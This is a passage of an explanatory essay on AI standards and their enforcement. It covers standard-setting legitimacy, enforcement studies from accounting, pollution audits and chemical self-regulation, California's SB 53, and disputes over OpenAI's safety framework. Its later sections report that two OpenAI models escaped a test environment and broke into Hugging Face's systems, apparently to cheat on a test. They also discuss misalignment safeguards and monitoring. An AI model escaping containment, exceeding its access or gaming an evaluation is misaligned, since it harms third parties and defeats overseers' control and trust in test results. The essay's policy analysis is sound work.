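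To judge whether such a procedure is good enough, Mueller and Yoo distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. A standard has internal legitimacy if the people who help write it and the companies that might adopt it accept the process. It has external legitimacy if society at large accepts it. They consider external legitimacy at least as important for AI. Open meetings and fair voting can do a lot to build internal legitimacy. But a rejected job applicant who never knew the committee existed has less reason to accept its limit just because its members thought the discussion was fair.

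Both kinds also depend on what people think of a process, which is a weak test of whether it deserves their trust. The public may not object to a standard simply because nobody has heard of it. Before EU lawmakers voted on the AI Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, instead urged them to ask how much political power they were delegating to private organisations.

The strongest protection in the European system is the Commission's power to reject a standard, as it did when it turned down ISO/IEC 42001 for the purposes of the Act. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration after an inquiry into a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully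 reviews the substance of their standards, but she encouraged it to press them to be more open.

This power works best when the law sets a definite requirement for the Commission to check. Officials can reject a draft that omits human oversight, because the Act requires it. If the Act doesn't specify a tolerable gap between groups, they have much less basis for preferring 10 points to 20. The Commission maintains that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content once the standard satisfies the law. When the Ombudsman opened the inquiry, she observed in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

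### Which choices need a public decision

Committees may prefer to leave out a controversial number. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the European standard on accuracy gives metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. Bisconti and Galisai defend this omission in general standards, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want each sector to have its own standard with its own thresholds. Those thresholds would be more sensible, but somebody would still have to choose how many missed diagnoses to accept.

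Without a public standard, the developer or user of an AI system will set its own. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that courts can then end up judging a company by its own internal documents. Its example is the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard specified an acceptable error rate. A limit might have led to an earlier correction, but only if someone had measured the errors and acted on them.

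A practical way to divide the work is to ask whether an experiment could settle a disagreement. Two engineers can use statistics to settle how many applicants a reliable test needs, but more engineering won't settle whether 18 points is too much when they already agree on every result.

| Question for the bias test | Who should settle it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How should developers calculate and report each measure? | Engineers | Any clear method will do if everyone uses the same one |
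| How many applicants does the test need? | Engineers | Statistics gives the answer for a chosen level of certainty |
| Which groups should it compare? | A public body | The choice determines whom the rule protects |
| Which measure of fairness counts? | A public body | Different measures favour different applicants |
| How large a gap is tolerable? | A public body, with engineers' advice | Engineers can estimate what each limit would cost, but not whether it is worth the cost |
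| What happens if the result is uncertain? | A public body | Either the applicants or the developer must bear the risk of a mistake |

Tests for dangerous capabilities can be divided in much the same way. Engineers can run the simulated break-ins and advise on how closely these resemble an attack on a real hospital network. Whether the limit should be five or seven out of ten depends on how much risk hospitals and their patients should bear so that other people can use the model.

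A public decision can come from an agency as well as a legislature. In 1978, US federal agencies issued guidelines on hiring tests that specified how to compare groups, how large a difference counts as a problem and what evidence shows that a test predicts job performance. The four-fifths rule comes from these guidelines. Employers could read the threshold, and the public knew which agencies were responsible for it. But according to Just Security, the agencies wrote the guidelines for pencil-and-paper tests, and nobody has produced an equivalent for AI.

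People may not accept rules written by a public body either. A Canadian AI bill introduced in 2022 left a government ministry to define terms such as "high-impact" in later regulations, with no further debate in parliament. Companies, unions, academics and civil society groups all objected that they couldn't evaluate a law whose substance hadn't been written yet, and the bill died in 2025. European lawmakers could avoid both problems by debating the tolerable gap themselves and putting it in the Act, or by having the Commission consult the public and specify the gap in its request to CEN and CENELEC. The committee would then only have to work out how to measure it.

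## Do companies follow a standard that nobody enforces?

Suppose European lawmakers set the tolerable gap for hiring tools at 10 points. A company whose tool has a gap of 18 points would have to pay to fix it or lose sales by withdrawing it. The best evidence on whether companies accept such costs without pressure comes from cases where the standard stayed the same but enforcement varied. AI standards are too new for there to be many such cases, but researchers have carefully studied some in accounting and pollution control.

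### One accounting standard, different enforcement

From 2005 the EU required many companies to prepare their accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which many other countries adopted at about the same time. Several studies found that shares then became easier to trade. Investors trade more readily when they trust a company's accounts, so the standard seemed to have worked.

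Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tested whether the standard itself had improved liquidity, which measures how cheaply and easily investors can trade a share. They asked securities regulators, accountants and academics whether and when 56 countries had substantially changed how they enforced financial reporting between 2001 and 2009. Such changes could include creating a new supervisory agency or starting to review companies' accounts proactively. The researchers then compared the dates of the enforcement changes with shifts in liquidity.

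| What changed | Where | What happened to liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| The standard and its enforcement, together | Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, the UK | Rose by 18% to 23% |
| The standard only | Other adopting countries, including some with strong legal systems | Little or no change |
| Enforcement only, some time after IFRS | Sweden, Hong Kong, Turkey | Rose |
| Enforcement only, without IFRS | Japan | Rose |

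Some companies had already chosen to use the IFRS accounting standards before they became compulsory, so the requirement barely changed their accounting. Their shares also became easier to trade, but only in the countries that tightened enforcement at the same time. This comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of enforcement from the effect of the standards.

Christensen and colleagues are cautious about what caused the gains. Countries that tightened enforcement may have changed other things too, such as the regulation of auditors, and enforcement may need good standards to work. Liquidity is also an indirect measure, since it reflects what investors did, not how closely companies followed the rules. In a published reply, *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, Barth and Israeli (2013) argued that the evidence, taken at face value, suggests both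 enforcement and the standard contributed to the gains. Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024) were still investigating the question in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*.

Even on Barth and Israeli's reading, the study counts against the idea that a standard works by itself. Unlike most AI standards, IFRS was compulsory in the countries that adopted it, yet the benefits were hard to find where enforcement stayed the same.

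### Changing who pays the auditor

A study in the Indian state of Gujarat measured compliance directly. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state's Pollution Control Board. In the year before the study, the board ordered water or electricity cut off at about 10% of the plants. It could also withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

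The weakness was that each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably never took the measurements.

In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 plants and worked with the board to change this arrangement for them (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Both groups of plants faced the same pollution limits and legal penalties.

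| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |

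Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants with ordinary audits. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but only 41% of the repeat readings were within it. Most of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

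The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants with reformed audits. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution honestly and did so when they had a financial incentive.

The plants with reformed audits also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water, with no significant change in air pollution. Part of that estimate comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters.

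The board's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit. Plants therefore seem to have responded to the penalties they could expect in practice, which for small breaches were much milder than those in the written law.

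Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once, so they can't determine how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The researchers also warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer. About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit in the first year, and the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file, much as New York employers may have chosen not to publish poor bias audits. Very roughly, the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though the estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

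Some plants did comply without honest audits. In the ordinary group, about 56% of the repeat readings were within the limit. But because the audits were unreliable, the regulator couldn't tell which plants complied.

### A code of conduct without penalties

The American chemical industry tried a voluntary standard without outside checks or real penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of chemical companies. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

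Responsible Care required companies to have certain procedures but let them set their own targets. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and might satisfy the code by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

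This arrangement might still have worked if companies had shamed their worst performers at meetings, come to see pollution as unacceptable, or learned better methods from each other. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, looked for such effects in the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

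The members had dirtier facilities than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, but members did not.

The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared companies with their own records before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer significant. But few companies joined or left in those years, so this comparison couldn't reveal much. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier. And the emissions data don't measure whether members became better at preventing accidents, which the code also covered.

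Still, King and Lenox found no sign that the code made its members cleaner. They suspect that some companies joined for protection, because membership made them look responsible to outsiders who couldn't measure what they were doing. An AI developer could get similar protection from a published safety framework, which also lets the company set its own targets.

### What has taken a regulator's place

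Self-regulation has worked better where breaking the rules harmed the members themselves. King and Lenox note many successful examples among people who share a fishery or a forest. If a fishing community takes too much, its members soon catch less. A chemical company's pollution mostly harms its neighbours, and the company suffers mainly through damage to the industry's reputation. Its trade association can protect that reputation by reducing pollution or by improving public relations, which may be cheaper.

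Nuclear power is a more relevant success, because an accident harms outsiders. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American reactors, and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute dealt with few companies, and regulation limited competition among them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute therefore did much of the checking itself but relied on a regulator for the strongest sanction.

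Outside pressure can also come from campaigners and customers. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) says that effective programmes use pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He adds that they need impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and a forum for changing the rules. The chemical industry was already moving towards outside verification when King and Lenox published their results. King reports that a federal government report credited their research with helping the programme improve. That suggests a voluntary code can become stronger, although here it took an unflattering study based on data that the government had forced companies to publish.

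### What California's law requires

California's SB 53 applies in full to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025) lists four kinds of breach, and the state would be more likely to discover some than others.

| What a large developer must do | How the state might discover a breach |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and the other required documents | Anyone can check the company's website |
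| Report critical safety incidents | A victim, a journalist or an employee reveals one |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | An employee or an outside test contradicts the company |
| Follow its own safety framework | Mainly through employees or internal records |

A company normally has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). The law also protects whistleblowers. Developers must remind safety staff of their rights every year, and an employee who reports a problem gets monthly updates on the investigation (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). These protections matter because employees are often the only people who know whether a company ran the tests it promised in its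 framework.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but earlier versions of the bill were stricter. A draft described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. According to a California Legislature analysis, later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception for misleading statements, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The state therefore learns less about near misses. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

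Supporters of the final version see its modest requirements as an advantage. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York and Illinois have passed comparable laws, so a developer may have to comply with more than one state's law.

### The first year of enforcement

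California has sued one AI developer since SB 53 came into force, but perhaps not under that law. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

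California accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also calls the company a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that endangers or obstructs the public. The summary in the California Attorney General's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), does not specify whether the state also wants penalties under SB 53. California doesn't appear to have collected any such penalty by early December 2026.

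The case is still useful evidence about enforcement. The state sued about four months after the incident, and the subpoena let it demand information that OpenAI hadn't chosen to publish. But the state investigated after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in at another company. A skipped test that led to no visible incident would be much harder to find.

### When breaking the law pays

A company that cares only about money gains by breaking a rule when

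*G* > *p* × *F*

where *G* is what it gains from the breach, *p* is the chance that the state catches and fines it, and *F* is the fine. SB 53 limits *F* to $1 million per violation. The other figures below are assumptions, chosen only to illustrate the calculation.

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $500 million, about the smallest that the penalties cover. A new model would raise its revenue by 10%, and skipping a test that its safety framework promises would let it release the model a week earlier. The company would gain $500 million × 0.1 ÷ 52, or about $960,000. With a 10% chance of the maximum fine of $1 million, its expected fine would be $100,000. Breaking the law would therefore earn the company nearly ten times its expected fine, and even a 90% chance of getting caught wouldn't deter it.

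A larger developer has more to gain, but the maximum fine stays the same. With revenue of $20 billion, a week's head start would be worth about $38 million. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have avoided a fixed maximum by linking penalties to the cost of computing. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives SB 1047's limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the computing cost $1 billion, a 10% chance of the maximum first penalty would be an expected fine of $10 million. That would easily deter the smaller developer but not the larger one. Fines under the EU's AI Act can also rise with a company's turnover.

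Fines are only part of what a company risks. If *R* is the business it would lose when the public found out, *L* is what it would owe after a disaster, and *q* is how much the skipped test raises the chance of that disaster, then breaking the rule pays when

*G* > *p*(*F* + *R*) + *qL*

Suppose the company would lose 2% of a year's revenue if the state caught it skipping the test, and that skipping the test adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 billion, the damage threshold for a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

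| Illustrative amounts | Developer with $500 million revenue | Developer with $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing a week earlier | $0.96 million | $38 million |
| Expected fine | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Expected loss of business | $1 million | $40 million |
| Expected liability | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Total expected loss** | **$2.1 million** | **$41.1 million** |

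On these assumptions, neither company should skip the test, but the larger one's reputation is almost its only reason to follow the rule. If its chance of getting caught were 5%, its expected loss would fall to about $21 million and skipping the test would pay. The calculation suggests that better checking would deter large developers more than a moderately higher fine would. Raising the fine tenfold adds only $0.9 million to the larger company's expected loss, while raising the chance of detection from 10% to 20% adds about $40 million.

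Nobody seems to have measured how much business an AI developer would lose over a skipped safety test. Even losing one customer in fifty for a year may be too high an estimate, because a missing test for biological weapons would not affect many customers, and they might not care. The liability figure is also uncertain. A developer with revenue of $500 million might go bankrupt long before paying $1 billion, and optimistic managers could easily convince themselves that skipping the test added no risk.

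A lawsuit could also lead to an order to stop development, not just damages. Four days before California sued OpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If courts accept such claims, an order to stop work might cost a company far more than any fine under SB 53. Courts may also reject the claims, so it is too early to quantify this risk.

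The state might also count several violations. A developer that skipped a test, described it as complete and then failed to report an incident could owe up to $3 million. That would still be small for a company with billions in revenue.

Companies don't decide everything by such calculations. Many managers obey the law because it is the law, and some developers worry about the dangers of their own models. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in 2026 until it had stronger security controls, and wrote that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it took these steps after its models had broken into Hugging Face, so this example doesn't show what a company would do before an embarrassing incident.

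OpenAI also asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. This fits the safety-testing game, where both firms gain if both have to test. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford the monitoring. Both motives are plausible, and either way OpenAI asked for a rule that would bind other companies too.

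### From smokestacks to language models

Pollution is easier to check than AI. In Gujarat, the limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could sample the same chimney about ten days later with the same type of equipment. AI tests are harder to repeat because their results depend on the model version, the settings and how hard the testers try.

This makes it risky to copy the Gujarat bonus directly. Duflo and colleagues paid auditors more when their readings were close to a second team's repeat readings, which worked because both teams were measuring the same thing. AI auditors paid this way might all run the same standard tests, agree closely and miss the same dangerous capability. It would probably be better to pay them for finding problems that a second team can confirm, although that could encourage them to report trivial ones.

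Randomly assigning auditors and paying them centrally should be easier to transfer to AI, since neither requires agreement on what to measure. An AI auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor hired by a textile plant. But very few organisations can test a frontier model well, so there might not be many auditors to draw from. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complicated fields such as finance, and the same probably applies to AI.

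The accounting study is a looser analogy. Accountants had decades of shared practice and professional training before IFRS became compulsory, and regulators could recognise badly prepared accounts. An agency that started to enforce AI standards would often have to decide what good practice was at the same time. The same enforcement effort might therefore achieve less at first.

The chemical industry may be the closest match to AI, because Responsible Care also asked companies to set and pursue their own goals. But King and Lenox could evaluate it only because American factories had to report their emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers have no duty to report a comparable measure of danger, so outsiders might not be able to tell which developers were ignoring a voluntary standard.

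Together, the three studies give good reason to doubt that an unenforced AI standard would change much where following it is expensive. They are less useful for predicting how well enforcement would work. The Gujarat auditors knew exactly what counted as a breach, whereas SB 53 requires developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves, often in vague terms. A dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was largely about what the framework's words meant.

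## Who decides what an unclear standard means?

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex mainly because they read one row of a table differently. Lawyers have long dealt with such disagreements. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. A car is obviously a vehicle, but people could argue about a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric car. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe where the words alone don't give an answer, a feature Hart called "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

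Hart gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove the fringe of unclear cases. First, the people who write a rule can't foresee everything that will happen. Second, because they never thought about electric toy cars, they never decided how much a quiet park matters compared with a child's fun, so somebody has to decide that when the case comes up. Hart still thought rules were useful, since most cases fall in the core.

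The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even a rule's core meaning depends on its purpose. If veterans wanted to put an army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, few people would think the rule was meant to stop them, although a truck is certainly a vehicle.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish precise rules from broad standards. In this sense, a "standard" is a kind of legal wording, not a technical specification. "Don't drive faster than 30 miles per hour" is a precise rule, because drivers know the limit in advance. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a broad standard, because a police officer or a judge decides afterwards what was reasonable. The precise rule is easier to apply but fits some cases badly. It allows a driver to do 30 on an icy road and forbids a father to do 35 while taking an injured child to hospital.

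The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they are most worthwhile when the same situation comes up often, as speeding does. Developers release frontier models much less often, and each may raise a new question. That favours broad wording, which makes the choice of interpreter more important.

Companies' safety frameworks contain both kinds of wording, and critics have challenged companies over both. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives examples collected by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI developers. Google had promised to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with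 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When challenged, Google said that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further evaluations.

xAI had a precise rule. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing this limit, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Nobody could argue about the number, so the argument was about which models it covered.

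### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists dangerous capabilities, the risk that each creates and the safeguards that each requires. One row covers models with "High" cybersecurity capability, which could automate serious cyberattacks. If OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which are protections against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. The column mentions no further condition.

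According to the risk column in the same row, a model able to get around OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A model with long-range autonomy can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing it without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own framework requires for that classification, and so of breaking SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI replied that the framework requires those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked.

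Let *C* stand for High cyber capability and *A* for long-range autonomy. For a model in large-scale internal use, the two readings are:

- Midas Project: the safeguards are required if *C*.
- OpenAI: the safeguards are required if *C* and *A*.

| High cyber capability (*C*)? | Long-range autonomy (*A*)? | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Not required | Not required |
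| Yes | Yes | Required | Required |
| Yes | No | **Required** | **Not required** |
| Yes | Nobody knows | **Required** | **Unclear** |

The difference had practical consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitored the model's internal use, but only after the model had acted. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the safeguards report its framework requires in such cases.

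In the same system card, OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous", explained what it had meant and promised to clarify the wording in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, writing, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI was probably right that the wording was unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 LessWrong post by a writer who distrusted OpenAI and had no reason to help it, had already gone through the document line by line. Even so, it could conclude only that High cyber capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, and noted that long-range autonomy might be the real trigger.

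Still, the rest of the framework fits the Midas Project's reading slightly better. A separate entry on long-range autonomy already suggests a misalignment report for any autonomous model with a High capability, so the cyber row would add little if it also depended on autonomy. An appendix also lists a lack of autonomy as one way to show that a model is safe enough. That suggests the developer of a non-autonomous model still has to write the report, but can complete it by showing that the model isn't autonomous. OpenAI's reading, however, fits the purpose of the safeguards better, because a model that can't act alone for long is unlikely to sabotage anything.

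### When nobody can measure the condition

Even a ruling in OpenAI's favour would not have resolved the last row of the table. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, along with its own experts' judgement. The outside evidence in the system card is mixed. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours, but it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

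OpenAI handled similar doubt about the model's cyber capability differently. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, both readings would have required the safeguards. An interpreter would therefore have had to decide both what the row meant and who should bear the risk when a test is inconclusive.

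No authority has publicly decided the question either. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, the office had published no view on the disputed row. Its November lawsuit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, and the front page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. A court could decide that whole case without considering what "in conjunction with" meant.

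### Had a model reached "Critical"?

The July attack raised a similar question about the framework's highest level, "Critical". OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a model at this level until it had specified strong enough safeguards. A model reaches Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

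The models that broke into Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said these models seemed to have reached Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought so on "a plain reading", because the models had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he thought this could be disputed, because the phrase "all severity levels" might require the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system, and it was unclear whether the models had found one.

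The first definition also requires "many" systems, but the reported break-ins involved only a few. The second is easier to meet because one new attack might be enough. Somebody would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was well defended, whether the attack was new or a clever combination of old methods, and whether "pass this cybersecurity test" counts as a general goal.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the definition, but promised a technical report after a review. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical, and described this as separate from the Hugging Face incident. On 1 September, it confirmed the classification in *Path to Astra* and said Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. So OpenAI was willing to use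 its highest category, but outsiders still don't know how it applied the definition to the models that attacked Hugging Face.

By then it was also less clear which document was legally binding. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its official framework under SB 53. This framework repeats the Critical cyber definition almost word for word as "Tier 3", but its section on safety mitigations doesn't include the promise to halt development. Gallagher reports that Anthropic also wrote a separate, thinner document for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect.

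The new document soon led to another dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a Midas Project complaint that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. The framework commits the company to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so OpenAI can argue that tiers were not appropriate for these models unless somebody else decides what is appropriate.

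### How accountants and the EU settle such questions

Accountants regularly face transactions that their standards don't mention. Anyone with a question about the international standards (IFRS) can send it to an Interpretations Committee with 14 voting members, including auditors and people who prepare company accounts. The committee publishes a draft answer for comment and then issues a final one, unless the standard-setting board objects.

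For example, the relevant standards were older than bitcoin, so companies didn't know whether to record cryptocurrency as cash, a financial asset or something else. In 2019 the committee answered that a typical cryptocurrency is an intangible asset, like a patent, unless the company holds it for sale in the ordinary course of business. Companies no longer had to guess, though investors could disagree with the answer.

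In the United States, a private board supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes the accounting standards. The SEC's staff publish bulletins on how they will interpret the rules when they review companies' accounts. Issuing a bulletin is quick, but it can turn into rule-making without the usual consultation. In 2022 a bulletin told companies that looked after customers' cryptocurrency to record a matching liability on their balance sheets. Banks objected strongly, and Congress passed a resolution to overturn the bulletin. President Biden vetoed the resolution, but the staff withdrew the bulletin in January 2025.

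In the EU, the European Commission issues guidance on unclear rules, but courts decide what they mean. Under the AI Act, for example, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may take on the legal duties of a provider, but the Act doesn't specify how much modification that takes. Guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 set the threshold at a modification that uses roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Developers can plan around that figure, but it doesn't bind judges. If a case depends on what the Act means, a national court can refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer is authoritative.

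### Are courts enough?

Courts already interpret unclear words every day, so supporters of voluntary standards could argue that AI doesn't need a special body to do it. Courts have advantages over a committee, but they are badly suited to questions that come up just before a release.

| | Court | Interpretation committee or regulator's staff |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is the answer? | Often years | Usually months, sometimes weeks |
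| What evidence can it get? | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Mostly what the questioner submits, unless the regulator can inspect |
| Who can ask? | Someone with a legal right to sue | Often anyone |
| Whom does the answer guide? | The parties, and others if a higher court rules | Everyone who uses the standard |

The most obvious problem is that courts are slow. In *James Elliott*, the case about Irish building stone, the Irish High Court ruled in 2011, but the Court of Justice did not answer the question about the European standard until 2016. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra within seven months of GPT-5.3-Codex. A judgment on the February dispute could easily arrive after OpenAI had retired the model and rewritten the disputed row. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already revising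 the framework.

Courts are much better at finding facts than the accountants' committee. California alleges that OpenAI missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its AI agents had escaped from their test environment. It also alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. A court can order OpenAI to produce logs and employees that could help confirm or refute these claims. The committee has no comparable power and rarely needs it, because it answers general questions rather than deciding whether a particular company broke the rules.

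Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could publish its accusation but couldn't ask a judge to rule on it. A developer that wants to know its duties before a release generally can't get a ruling either, because courts decide actual disputes and don't give advice. Federal agencies can also investigate. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of a widening Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. But an investigation may end in a settlement that doesn't clarify the disputed words.

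A ruling on OpenAI's framework would also be of limited use to other companies, because each developer writes its own. Google's framework has no row with the words "in conjunction with", so Google would learn little from a decision about them. If all developers used one common standard, a single ruling could settle the question for everyone. A court could still establish a valuable general principle, for instance that a developer must assume a capability is present if it can't test for it. But somebody would first have to bring a suitable case.

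### Do authors know best?

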